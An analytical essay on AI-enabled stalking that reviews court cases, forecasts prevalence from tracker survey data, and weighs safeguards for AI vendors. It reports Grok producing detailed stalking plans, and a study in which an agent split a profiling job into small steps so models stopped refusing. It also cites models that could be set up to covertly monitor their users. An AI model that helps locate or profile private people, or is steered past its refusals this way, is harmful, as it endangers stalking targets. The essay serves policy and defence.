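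According to the complaint, an automated system at OpenAI flagged his account in August 2025 for content about mass-casualty weapons and deactivated it, but an employee reviewed the decision the next day and reversed it. Doe reported him to the company in November. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing more. She does not have his chat logs, so the complaint's account of ChatGPT's side of the conversations relies on the reports he sent her and what he said about them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reported OpenAI's statement that it had kept improving how ChatGPT responds in sensitive moments, working with mental health clinicians. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Poritz, 2026) reported that a judge kept the account closed that month. The ruling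 did not settle whether OpenAI was at fault.

Doe makes some of the same claims as the people who sued Apple over AirTags, including that the product had a defective design. That claim is probably harder for her, because the federal judge in the Apple case gave weight to the fact that an AirTag exists only to track things, and ChatGPT has many other uses. Her better argument may be negligent entrustment, which means giving something to a person when you know, or should know, that they are likely to hurt others with it. Apple generally didn't know which of its customers were stalkers. Doe says OpenAI did know, because its own system had flagged the man and she had told the company about him.

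In a Florida case, by contrast, OpenAI alerted the FBI to Darren Zhou, who had used ChatGPT to plan the kidnapping, rape and murder of his ex-girlfriend (Lopez 2026, *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*). Zhou pleaded guilty (Colton 2026, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*) and received eight years' probation (Lopez 2026). Without the alert, his ex-girlfriend might not have learned of the plan until he acted on it.

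### Advice and encouragement

Brett Dadig's case is probably the best-known example of stalking with a chatbot. Between May and November 2025, he harassed 11 women in five American states. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, posted their names and locations, and threatened to break their jaws. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 and had relied on advice from an AI chatbot, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison (WPXI, *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online*, 2026).

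ChatGPT's contribution is less clear than the headlines suggested. Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* quotes passages where ChatGPT supposedly told Dadig that his critics were making him relevant, and that he should keep messaging women and go where the "wife type" gathers, such as athletic communities. These quotations come from Dadig's podcast and posts. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* also presents the encouragement as Dadig's claim. Dadig, who calls himself "God's assassin", is not a reliable witness to what ChatGPT told him, though that kind of flattery was a known fault of ChatGPT in 2025.

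The FBI's account of how Dadig found the women involves no AI. *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint* (Nestoryak, 2025) covers three of them and does not mention ChatGPT. Dadig met one at an event, took her parents' phone numbers from her phone and, the following Monday, appeared at the Pilates studio where she worked. He had been on a few dates with another. An affidavit includes only what the FBI needs for a charge, so the omission doesn't prove that he never asked a chatbot for help. But on the public evidence, AI played too small a part for the case to count as AI-enabled stalking. Prosecutors didn't accuse OpenAI of anything, as FindLaw notes.

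A chatbot can give worse advice than Dadig described. Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* that Grok gave journalists a stage-by-stage plan for stalking an ex, including particular spyware products, and suggested places to wait for a real celebrity. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI resisted the same requests. Nobody has shown that a stalker followed Grok's plan, and abusers knew much of what it covered long before chatbots. It would probably have the most effect on someone who had not yet thought of spyware, much as AirTag advertising may have given jealous husbands the idea of tracking in 2021.

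### Whether an agent has kept watch on anyone

None of these cases involves an AI agent that kept watching a person on its own. Neither do the incidents listed under *Stalkers* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. In late 2026, the incidents it listed in which stalkers used AI were the Dadig case, the Queensland posters and two plate-reader cases.

The lack of known cases is unlikely to be because AI agents can't monitor people. Checking a few public pages every day for a new photograph or a change of job is easier than identifying an anonymous person, which agents could already do in early 2026. Perhaps few stalkers have used agents this way, since an ex-partner can learn a good deal by looking at the pages himself, or perhaps some have and nobody noticed.

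The known cases came to light because the men revealed some of what they had done. Dadig talked about ChatGPT on his podcast, Doe's ex-boyfriend sent her the reports, and Bakely's ex-boyfriend told her about the cameras. An AI agent that reads public pages leaves nothing on the target's car or phone, and the record of its activity is in the stalker's account. If he turns up at her new flat, she will probably suspect that a friend told him or that he used a tracker, and the police may never ask about his chatbot.

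The absence of known cases does put a rough limit on how common this can be. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one in 500 such cases ends up in a public record that mentions the agent. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 394,000 Americans were tracked electronically in 2019. If agents had been used to watch that many people, there would be nearly 800 known cases. With 10,000 victims there would be about 20, and finding none would be very surprising. With 1,000 there would be two on average, and none about one time in seven. With 100 there would most likely be none. The absence therefore makes tens of thousands of victims unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a few hundred.

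Even that limit is loose for recent months, because cases take time to surface. Goodson's searches began almost two years before his arrest, and Dadig pleaded guilty ten months after the first offences. A stalker who set up an AI agent in the summer of 2026 would probably not appear in court records before 2027. GPS stalking was also slow to show up, and the Stalking Resource Center knew of only two cases by early 2003.

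## A forecast of AI-enabled stalking from the tracker record

American survey figures on electronic tracking are a better starting point for forecasting AI-enabled stalking than court cases, which surface too slowly. The surveys cover both stalkers' adoption of a cheap tool and stalking as a whole. They suggest that most AI-enabled stalking in the next few years will come from people who would have stalked somebody anyway. The main difference from trackers is that AI should help strangers and distant ex-partners most.

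### A model with two sources of cases

The number of people whom stalkers target with a new tool in a year is roughly:

targets = (stalkers × share who adopt the tool) + (everyone else × share the tool draws in)

The part for stalkers measures method substitution, and the part for everyone else measures new entrants. "Stalkers" means people who would have stalked somebody that year with or without the tool. They are not a fixed group. *Stalking Infographic*, an awareness leaflet, reports that one stalker in three has stalked before, which would make most of them first-time stalkers. The model assumes one stalker per target, which is only roughly true, since a third of victims in 2016 reported two or more stalkers.

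The starting values come from the 2019 survey. Of 3.4 million victims, 80% faced stalking with technology, and 14% of those reported electronic tracking. That is about 394,000 people, or 380,000 if calculated from the rounded figures. "Everyone else" is the other 257 million US residents aged 16 or over. Because that group is 75 times as large as the number of victims, even a tiny share of it would add many cases. A tool that drew in one person in 1,000 would create 257,000 new stalkers.

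Harm also depends on how long and how closely a stalker watches each target. The table uses months of tracking as a crude measure, with invented averages of three months for existing stalkers and one month for new entrants. The changes in the last three rows are also invented.

| | All stalking victims | Tracked | Tracked, but no unwanted calls or texts | Months of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
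| 2019 survey | 3.42 million | 394,000 | 168,000 (43%) | 1.2 million |
| Twice as many stalkers use trackers | 3.42 million | 788,000 | 336,000 (43%) | 2.4 million |
| One other person in 1,000 starts tracking | 3.68 million | 651,000 | 425,000 (65%) | 1.4 million |
| The same stalkers track for twice as long | 3.42 million | 394,000 | 168,000 (43%) | 2.4 million |

The survey's tracking question can't distinguish new stalkers from existing stalkers who switched to tracking, because both raise the number of people who report being tracked. Only new stalkers raise the total number of stalking victims, but an increase of 257,000 is less than the roughly 330,000 needed to rule out chance.

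The question about unwanted calls and texts could be a better way to detect new entrants. A man who already stalks his ex-wife often phones her too, while somebody who has just started checking a map may never contact his target. According to the Office on Violence Against Women's tables, 43% of tracked victims in 2019 had received no unwanted calls, voice messages or texts. If none of the new entrants called or texted, that share would rise to 65%, a change about three and a half times its standard error. If half of them did, it would reach only 46%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The share would also include victims whose stalkers turned to trackers because their numbers had been blocked. The clearest evidence would come from a new question asking tracked victims what else the person had done, and whether it began before the tracking.

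If the same stalkers tracked for twice as long, the months of tracking would double, but every count in the table would stay the same. The survey measures how long the stalking lasted but not how long the tracking did, so it would miss longer tracking, the most predictable effect of cheap trackers.

### AI and trackers on each part of the full cost

| | Tracker | AI system that searches for and watches people |
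|---|---|---|
| Money | About $30 to $45 for the first month | Nothing, or a few dollars a search |
| Skill | Little | Little, though the user has to recognise wrong answers |
| Time | Minutes to place, then time spent looking at the map | Minutes to ask, and an AI agent could do the checking |
| Access | Car, bag, coat or a child's belongings | None, but the user needs a name, photograph or username |
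| Risk of being caught | The target may find the device or get an alert | Nothing for the target to find, but the AI company may keep a record |
| What it reveals | Where the target is, often within minutes | Home, workplace, accounts and posts, but rarely a live position |

Trackers were already cheap by 2020, so AI's lower price matters little. AI matters more for how it changes access and the risk of discovery. It is worse than a tracker at showing where somebody is right now, so an ex-husband with a key to his ex-wife's car would still learn more from a tag. If he uses both, AI adds to the tracking rather than replacing it.

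Removing the need for access matters most to stalkers who lack access. The next table, calculated from the 2019 survey's percentages, shows how often different kinds of stalkers combined physical stalking with technology.

| Stalker | Victims | Share stalked both in person and with technology |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-partner | 650,000 | 71% |
| Current partner | 198,000 | 59% |
| Friend, colleague, neighbour or other acquaintance | 1,286,000 | 52% |
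| Stranger | 619,000 | 32% |
| Victim could not say | 475,000 | 20% |

Strangers were split almost evenly among those who stalked only in person, only with technology, and both ways. One likely reason is that a stranger often has only one way to reach the target. He may see a woman at the gym without knowing her name, or follow her account without knowing her city. AI that can identify an account's owner and then find an address would give the online stalker a way to reach her in person. If one in ten of the 216,000 strangers who used only technology also started turning up in person, the total number of victims would stay the same, but about 22,000 more people would face both kinds of stalking. In 2019, victims of both kinds were more than twice as likely to fear death or physical harm as those stalked only with technology.

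Ex-partners who live far away would gain for a similar reason. In the 2016 survey, the stalking had stopped for 62% of victims by the time of the interview. Of those, 8%, or about 190,000 people, said it stopped because they had moved, according to the Office on Violence Against Women. Another 23% credited blocking or changing a phone number, email address or account. Both defences depend on the stalker not finding the new details. If AI helped stalkers find one in ten of the people who had moved, about 19,000 people a year would lose the protection of the move. Because they were already victims, most of the harm would appear as longer stalking rather than new cases.

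The risk of being caught is harder to compare. An AI search leaves nothing with the target, but the AI company may be able to read what the user asked, whereas Hanson and Finklea note that end-to-end encryption prevents even Apple from seeing where an AirTag is. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, says federal agents gave a local sheriff's office two months of ChatGPT messages from Darren Zhou, a Florida man whom OpenAI had reported to the FBI. It adds that such referrals are still rare. Zhou had also written openly about his plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, and a man who only asks where a woman works now gives a company much less to notice.

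Surveys will also miss more AI-enabled stalking than electronic tracking, because the target has nothing to find. When Cantor and colleagues tested the survey question on electronic tracking, several people said they wouldn't necessarily know if someone had tracked them. Someone whose public posts an AI agent reads every morning must be even less likely to know.

### What the model gives for AI

No national survey has covered AI, so the share of stalkers who adopt it has to be estimated by judgement. Trackers offer a rough guide. By 2019, nineteen years after the first documented GPS case, 11.5% of US stalking victims reported electronic tracking. AI should spread faster because many stalkers already have a chatbot on their phone. But stalking counts as AI-enabled only if the AI does a substantial part of the work, and an ex-partner often knows the victim's address already, so may not need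 AI to find it.

A reasonable middle guess for 2028 is that 5% of stalkers will use AI that way, against about 170,000 American targets. The tracker record only loosely limits how many new entrants to expect. Tracking rose by 110,000 people between 2016 and 2019. If a quarter of that increase came from new entrants, about one person in 9,000 began stalking because of the tools over those three years. AI is at an earlier stage, so half that rate, or about one in 20,000, seems a fair guess. That would add 13,000 targets, for a total of about 184,000, with 7% of them targeted by new entrants.

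The forecast is very uncertain. If between 2% and 10% of stalkers adopt AI, and the share of new entrants ranges from almost none to one in 5,000, the total falls between about 70,000 and 400,000. Even at the top of that range, new entrants would account for only about an eighth of cases. They would be the majority only if AI drew people in at a much higher rate than trackers seem to have done.

Two of the survey's existing questions cover tasks that AI could do for stalkers. In 2019, 955,000 victims said the stalker had harassed or repeatedly asked their friends and family for information about them, and 874,000 said the stalker had monitored them on social media. If stalkers use AI to find people, fewer should need to question relatives, much as fewer waited outside homes when tracking rose. A drop in either figure would not prove on its own that stalkers were using AI, because monitoring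 through social media fell by 18% between 2016 and 2019, before AI could have had an effect.

### Objections to the forecast

Many people who work with victims would say that motive limits stalking and cost hardly matters. In their view, a man obsessed with his ex-wife will find a way to follow her, and other men won't start just because it is free. The American figures partly support this, since stalking fell while trackers became cheaper.

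Research on situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by making particular offences harder, riskier or less rewarding, gives a reason to doubt that motive alone determines who stalks. In *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, Clarke and Mayhew (1988) studied suicide, which most people attribute entirely to motive. Suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975 as suppliers removed carbon monoxide from household gas, and relatively few people switched to another method. If ease affects suicide, it could plausibly affect whether a jealous boyfriend who has never thought of himself as a stalker tracks his partner.

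Displacement occurs when offenders who meet an obstacle move to another place, time, target or method. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of prevention projects in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations, while in 27% the benefits spread beyond what the project covered. Many offenders therefore gave up when a crime became harder, which implies that some people offend only because it is easy.

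But most of these studies cover crimes unlike stalking. A thief who can't steal one car may take another or go home, while a stalker usually wants one particular person and can change only his method. Substitution should therefore be more common among stalkers than among thieves. The studies also measured the effect of adding obstacles, whereas AI removes them, and people who would give up at an obstacle may not start stalking when it disappears. The objection about motive is probably right for most stalkers, which is why the forecast attributes most of the growth to people who would have stalked anyway. But the objection has little bearing on how long they keep watching.

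Another criticism is that the history of one product is a weak basis for predicting another. GPS trackers, stalkerware and Bluetooth tags provide less evidence than three independent precedents would, because similar kinds of men used them against similar kinds of women. All three also required access to the target's belongings, so the record can't show what happens when that requirement disappears.

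Social media would be a closer match for AI in this respect, since it let people look up strangers. But the Bureau of Justice Statistics changed its definitions and questions between its 2006 and 2016 surveys, so its estimates can't show whether stalking rose as Facebook spread. When *Protection Against Pursuit* compared cyberstalking with physical stalking using the 2006 data, criminologists were also still debating whether cyberstalking was a separate kind of victimisation or a variation of the same crime. The 2019 figures suggest that most cases are a variation, because 59% of people stalked with technology were also stalked in person. Some of the other 1.1 million might never have been stalked without the technology. Existing data can't answer this criticism, which is the main reason the forecast has a wide range.

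AI may also help targets and the police. A woman who has moved could ask a chatbot what information about her new address is online, then try to get it removed. She could also have the chatbot turn hundreds of messages into a timeline for a court. Zhou's messages to ChatGPT, together with the screenshots his ex-girlfriend had kept, gave the police evidence of planning as well as harassment.

These benefits mostly reach people who already know somebody is stalking them, and most victims never go to the police. Hiding is also hard because a target has to remove every trace of her address, while the stalker needs to find only one. AI could still shorten many cases, perhaps by enough to offset the cases it prolongs. Nobody has measured either effect, and the forecast covers only the number of targets.

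### Predictions that can be checked

The probabilities below are judgements made in December 2026. "Next US survey" means the next round of the Bureau's stalking survey, whenever it runs.

| Prediction | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, a court record describes an AI agent that kept checking on a target without a new request each time | 65% | Court records, AI Incident Database |
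| By the end of 2028, in most documented cases of AI-enabled stalking, the target already knew the stalker | 85% | The same, once there are at least 20 cases |
| Fewer than 5% of women in England and Wales are stalked in the year to March 2028 | 85% | Annual crime survey |
| The number of people tracked rises by a larger percentage than the number stalked | 85% | Next US survey |
| Fewer than 4 million Americans are stalked in a year | 70% | Next US survey |
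| Strangers account for less than a quarter of stalking victims (18% in 2019) | 85% | Next US survey |
| More than 40% of people stalked by strangers are stalked both in person and with technology (32% in 2019) | 35% | Next US survey |
| The survey has no question that names AI | 80% | Next US survey's questionnaire |

Some results would count heavily against the forecast. If the next US survey found well over 4 million victims, and most of those tracked had received no calls or texts, new entrants would be far more important than the model assumes. If the strangers' share rose above a quarter, removing the need for access would have changed who stalks. The survey could only just detect a rise to the 40% threshold for strangers who do both, since a rise of less than about ten points could be chance.

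The first American answers may be years away. The Bureau of Justice Statistics published its 2016 stalking results in April 2021 and its 2019 results in February 2022. In *National Crime Victimization Survey*, a request for federal approval, the Bureau seeks to continue the larger survey that includes the stalking questions until December 2028, with a new sample based on the 2020 census. A stalking round in that period is possible, but its results might not appear until 2030 or later, and the new sample could slightly affect comparisons with 2019.

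A large wave of new stalkers should show up first in data from England and Wales. *Stalking* (2026), an annual government release, uses the national crime survey to report the number of victims, the types of stalking and victims' personal characteristics. A rise alone would not show that AI was responsible, since stalking by partners and relatives was already increasing by March 2026.

Changes to the American questions could also spoil the comparison. Cantor and colleagues considered adding "without your permission" to the question on tracking, because some people had counted location sharing they had agreed to. In their online test, 26% of about 10,000 respondents said somebody had tracked them with a device or app in the previous year, compared with 0.15% in the 2019 survey. Much of that gap arises because the test used volunteers from a web panel, while the 2019 figure counts only people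 who met the full definition of stalking. If the Bureau rewords the question, it should give some respondents the old version so that forecasters can measure the effect.

Adding the words "artificial intelligence" to a question would probably not work. Cantor and colleagues advised against adding "e-tracker" because many people didn't know what it meant, and a victim is even less likely to know which software her stalker used. They recommended collecting a short summary of the most recent incident. Such summaries could record signs a victim notices, such as a fake image or a stranger who arrives at an address she never gave him.

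Only data on stalkers can show what share of them use AI and what share would not have stalked without it. Police and courts could record which tool a defendant used and whether he had stalked before using it. Researchers could ask people on probation for stalking the same questions, although those who were caught may differ from those who weren't. AI companies could count the accounts they close for trying to find or watch a particular person. In 2022 Hanson and Finklea suggested that Congress fund a study of trackers in stalking and other crimes, and the same study could now cover AI. It would be most useful if it began soon, because nobody can later measure how common AI-enabled stalking was in 2026.

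## Safeguards that AI vendors could take from the tracker record

AI companies could still add safeguards earlier than tracker makers did, because AI-enabled stalking seems rare so far and a few companies run most of the chatbots that an ordinary stalker would try first. The largest of these companies already forbid using their chatbots for stalking, but the chatbots follow the rules inconsistently. No major AI company is known to warn people that somebody is looking them up, although warnings did the most to expose hidden AirTags.

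### What the companies forbid

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has the more specific rules. Its *Usage Policy* forbids tracking people's location, movements, communications or online activities without their consent, whether live or from data collected earlier. It also forbids unmasking anonymous people, locating them or compiling dossiers on them in order to harass, surveil or harm them. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the terms, but the restrictions are older. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* kept limits on surveillance, tracking and profiling in 2025, and its support page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applied them to agents, which may not monitor people's online activity or movements "without notification or consent".

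The ban on monitoring people without their consent covers a man who wants a daily report on his ex-girlfriend's public posts, whatever reason he gives. A single polite request for an address is much harder to judge, because the ban on locating people depends on the user's purpose, which he can lie about or leave out. A drawback of the consent rule is that it has no exception for self-protection, though Anthropic makes exceptions for journalism, content moderation and tracking that people have agreed to. A woman who asks Claude to check every week whether her violent ex-husband still lives in another state would be breaking the rule.

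OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid harassment and any attempt to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. They do not mention stalking or location, and it is unclear whether a home address in a public database counts as private.

Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with government customers, and OpenAI reviews police uses case by case. Because police officers with plate readers account for much of the documented AI-enabled stalking, any such contract should require somebody to check the search logs regularly, without waiting for a victim to complain.

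xAI's rules were thinner when Dupré tested Grok in December 2025. The company's terms prohibited violating a person's privacy, but Grok's model card, which describes its safeguards, did not list stalking or requests for personal information among the harmful requests its filters should reject.

### Whether the chatbots comply

Anthropic tests its models on harmful requests before release and publishes the results in a system card. The card for Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model responded safely to 99.2% of single harmful requests in the Claude app. Without the app's built-in instructions, which is how outside developers can use it, the model responded safely to 96.65%, so unsafe responses were about four times as common.

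To test longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's goal and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. Anthropic substantially rewrote its tracking and surveillance test for Sonnet 5 to keep up with new kinds of misuse. In the app, Sonnet 5 did at least as well as its predecessor in every category of these tests. In one tracking test, it built a scheme for profiling people but declined to apply it to social media posts. Stopping there was reasonable, although the user could take the scheme to another chatbot.

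An outside test gave worse results. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to profile 30 consenting computer scientists from only a name and an institution. The table shows how often several of the models refused.

| Model | Without web search | With web search | Inside the researchers' own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 70% | 0% | 3% |
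| Qwen3 Coder (Alibaba) | 97% | 0% | 17% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (ByteDance) | 70% | 0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

The models rarely refused when they worked inside the researchers' agent, which made them useful by letting them search the web. Without web search, at most 7% of the facts that any model gave were correct. Google's "deep research" product, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused all 30 requests, but the same model refused only one inside the agent. The agent splits the job into small tasks, such as writing a search query or judging whether a web page is relevant, and none of these looks like profiling.

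The models date from 2024 and 2025. Academics want strangers to find their work, so a low refusal rate is not always a fault. But the agent went far beyond a professional profile. With OpenAI's or Google's models, it collected 70 to 101 facts per person for less than $3, while human experts collected about 15.

Journalists and campaigners have found similar gaps on a smaller scale. In January 2026 Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", without naming anyone, and all four refused. When he asked where else to look, Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT described the kinds of places that hold addresses and named sites only when he asked for a list. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak, a reporter, asked about himself and got both from ChatGPT, while Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, refused to give the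 phone number. ChatGPT had declined simple address requests in Dupré's test, so its answers seem to depend on the version, the name or the wording. In another test by Futurism, Grok declined to help a user meet an athlete at his home, but described the house and suggested other places to run into him.

### A counterpart for each tracker safeguard

| Tracker safeguard | AI counterpart | Who bears most of the burden |
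|---|---|---|
| Google's ban on stalkerware in its app store | Refusing a request | Users with good reasons to find somebody |
| Spotting a tag that keeps moving with a person | Spotting repeated tasks about one private person | The AI company, and users it wrongly suspects |
| The alert on the target's phone | A notice to the person being looked up | The target, who has to interpret it and act |
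| The signal that marks a device as a tracker | Agents that identify themselves to websites | AI companies and websites |
| Owner details that police can request | Account records | All users, whose conversations the company keeps |
| Apple and Google's shared specification | Common rules for AI companies | Companies that compete with each other |
| Control over the finding network's data | Limits on data brokers | Brokers, and people who must ask for deletion |

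### Refusing a request

The value of a refusal depends on what the user can do instead. People-search sites often sell addresses for a few dollars, so a chatbot that withholds one delays a determined ex-husband by a few minutes. Unmasking an anonymous account can take an investigator hours, so refusing to do that hinders a stalker much more. AI companies should therefore be strictest about tasks that are still difficult without AI, such as identifying anonymous people and locating a home from photographs.

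For refusals to work on an agent, a safeguard has to examine the whole job, not only its steps. A check could run just before the agent delivers its findings, when it is clear that they form a profile of a private person. Developers who build their own agents, as Chen and colleagues did, could still assemble the profile on their own computers, where the AI company couldn't see it.

Stricter refusals also get in the way of people tracing lost relatives, serving court papers or checking a man's name before a first date. Anthropic's figures for Sonnet 5 give a rough idea of the trade-off. The app's instructions cut unsafe answers by about three quarters but raised refusals of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects from 0.59% to 1.54%.

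### Noticing repeated tasks about one person

A phone detects a hidden tag by recognising the same identifier over time. An AI company would have to recognise when many requests are about the same person, even if the user types that person's full name one day and "my ex" the next. It would need a record of whom each user asks about, which a thief or a dishonest employee could use to find out who is hiding from whom.

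Repeated monitoring is much easier to detect when it is a scheduled task. Somebody who tells an agent to check a woman's accounts every morning has said that the checks will repeat, so the company doesn't have to infer it from separate requests. The agent could refuse to start a recurring task about a private person until the user explains who she is and whether she has agreed. A liar would get past the question, but it might stop a jealous boyfriend. Anthropic already forbids this kind of monitoring, so the question would only enforce an existing rule. Among these safeguards, it probably offers the most protection for the least intrusion, because it targets the constant watching that cheap trackers made possible.

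### How many innocent people a detector would flag

Companies could also scan all conversations for signs of stalking. Suppose a service has 100 million users and 100,000 of them use it to stalk somebody, which is about half the number of American targets forecast for 2028. Suppose a detector catches 99.2% of the stalkers and wrongly flags 1.54% of everyone else. These were Sonnet 5's rates on single requests, and they are probably optimistic here, because a stalker's question about a woman's workplace looks more innocent than most harmful requests. The detector would flag 99,200 stalkers and about 1.5 million innocent people, so 94% of the people flagged would be innocent.

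A company could improve on this by checking only users who ask about private individuals, say 10 million people including all the stalkers, and by checking suspicious cases a second time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage screen for cyberattacks. A quick check of signals inside the model covers all traffic, and a separate AI model examines whatever it flags.

The next table assumes that a second check still flags 90% of the stalkers and clears 95% of ordinary users. It also assumes that 50,000 of the innocent users are survivors who want to know where an abuser is and whose requests look exactly like a stalker's. All these numbers are invented.

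| | Users | Flagged by the first check | Still flagged after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalkers | 100,000 | 99,200 | 89,280 |
| Survivors checking on an abuser | 50,000 | 49,600 | 44,640 |
| Other innocent users | 9,850,000 | 151,690 | 7,585 |
| Stalkers as a share of those flagged | | 33% | 63% |

The second check clears nearly all the ordinary users, but survivors make up 85% of the innocent people still flagged. Better software would not solve this, because a survivor and a stalker may type the same words, and only the history between the two people distinguishes them.

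The response to a flag therefore matters as much as the flag's accuracy. Asking the user a question or declining to set up a daily check does limited harm to a survivor, but closing her account or reporting her to the police could do a great deal. A person should review the case before any step that serious. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 141,505 users left after the second check would occupy about 12 full-time employees for a year, which a company with 100 million users can afford. The bigger problem is privacy, since those employees would read the conversations of about 52,000 innocent people.

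A complaint from a target changes these odds. If half of the users reported as stalkers really are stalkers, the first check alone would flag about 50 stalkers and one innocent person among 100 reported users. Reviewers would still have to look at the history, because an abuser could file a false report against his ex-partner, and her requests about him might then seem to confirm it. But a company that handles reports well would probably find more stalkers per hour, and read fewer innocent people's conversations, than one that scans everybody.

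### Telling the person being looked up

The closest equivalent to a tracker alert would be a message such as "Someone has asked an AI service for your address." To send it, the company must know which person the user means, and Grok often mixed people up in Dupré's test. The company also needs a way to reach that person. A register of people who want such notices would provide one, but a list of names and contact details of people who fear being found would be a very attractive target for thieves.

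The notice might also reach the abuser. In the 2018 study by Freed and colleagues that Delano and colleagues cite, 67% of survivors said an abuser had been able to hack into their accounts remotely. Delano and colleagues also warn that visible security measures can lead an abuser who is often nearby to escalate his control. The target's own AI assistant may not be a safe channel either. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) found that almost all the models it tested could be set up to monitor their user covertly in more than 75% of cases.

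Automatically notifying people when someone searches for them would do the most damage when the searcher is a survivor of abuse. If she asked an AI agent whether her abusive ex-husband had moved, he would get the notice and could guess who had asked, even if it left out her name. Tag alerts rarely cause this problem, because few survivors hide a tag in an abuser's car. People would also soon learn to ignore the notices, because they would be common and most would come from harmless searches by employers, journalists and old classmates.

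A much narrower notice makes more sense. In April 2026 the woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe filed an emergency request, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026), asking the court to make OpenAI tell her if her ex-boyfriend tried to use ChatGPT again. She also wanted OpenAI to notify the police and any other potential victims named in his chats. In her case, the company knew who the stalker was, who the target was and how to reach her safely, so few of the problems above would arise. It would be harder for a reviewer to decide which other people in his chats to warn, because he might have written about some of them without intending to harm them, and a mistaken warning could terrify somebody for no reason.

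### Agents that identify themselves to websites

A conforming tag broadcasts a code that marks it as a tracker, and AI agents could do something similar when they visit a website. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which also hosts the tracker group, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is developing a standard way for automated visitors to prove who runs them. The company running the agent keeps a private cryptographic key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature, which nobody without the private key can forge.

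A social network could then limit how often agents view private people's profiles. It could also tell a member that automated agents had visited her page 30 times in a month, much like an unwanted-tracking alert. The network already knows whose page it is, so the AI company wouldn't need to identify her. If she complained, the network could give the AI company the times of the visits, which the company could use to find the account responsible.

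This works only if websites check signatures and treat unsigned automated visits with suspicion. Small sites may not bother, and an agent that works through the user's own browser can be hard to tell from the user. The signature should also name only the company, not the user, so that websites can't use it to follow people around the web. Tags had a similar problem when their identifiers changed too slowly. Websites might also use the standard mainly to favour agents from companies that pay them.

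### Records and reports

An AI search leaves nothing with the target, so she depends on the company's records. Doe sued on 9 April 2026, and four days later a judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers her ex-boyfriend's chat logs by 17 April, as Poritz reported. So a target can get such records quickly if she knows which company to ask and can afford a lawyer or find one who will take the case.

The 25-day minimum that Apple and Google set for keeping tag owners' details would often be too short for AI records, since known cases have taken months or years to surface. Keeping everyone's conversations for two years would help some targets, but it would expose every other user to data breaches and improper requests, including from police officers who want to read an ex-partner's chats. It would be better to preserve an account's records as soon as a target or the police report it, and to keep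 everyone else's for a shorter time.

Companies also need to act on the reports they receive. According to Edelson PC's complaint for Doe, OpenAI rejected her ex-boyfriend's appeal but later restored his account. He soon sent the safety team a link to a ChatGPT report that gave her full name and scored her behaviour. In November she sent OpenAI a report that gave his name and email address and asked for a permanent ban, but the reply came from the general support address. OpenAI said it was first informed of the situation on 8 April and suspended the account that day, which is hard to reconcile with the November reply she quotes.

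If what she says is accurate, the detector had raised an alarm and the target had identified herself, but nobody at OpenAI connected the two. A system that attaches a target's report to any earlier flags on the reported user's account would have shown both to one reviewer, and it would be far easier to build than a reliable detector. OpenAI says that it revokes access when it detects people using its tools to plan violence (OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*), but many stalkers never write down anything violent.

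### Shared rules and privately run models

Apple and Google could protect most phone users with one agreement because nearly all phones run their software. Many more companies sell AI models, and a stalker refused by one chatbot can try another, so how well each company's safeguards work depends partly on its weakest competitor. Common rules could cover what counts as monitoring a private person, how companies test for it and how they handle reports from targets. Shared lists of banned users would go further, but a survivor wrongly banned by one company could then lose access to the others too.

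Even a complete agreement would not cover models that people run on their own computers, which are like GPS trackers that fall outside the tag standard. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download, and no company can then close the user's account, keep a log or answer a target's complaint. A downloaded model can refuse a request, but its owner can retrain it to comply. OpenAI warns that training a model on another model's output can transfer abilities without the safeguards. It forbids people to train competing models this way, which also protects its business.

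Chen and colleagues' results suggest how useful such a model could already be. With Qwen3, their agent found about 19 facts per person, of which 78% were correct. Those 15 or so correct facts are about as many as the human experts found, but only a sixth as many as the agent found with Gemini. Such an agent still takes skill to build and a powerful computer to run. A stalker who works in IT could manage it, but a jealous husband with a phone would probably use whatever app he already has, at least until somebody sells him a ready-made agent.

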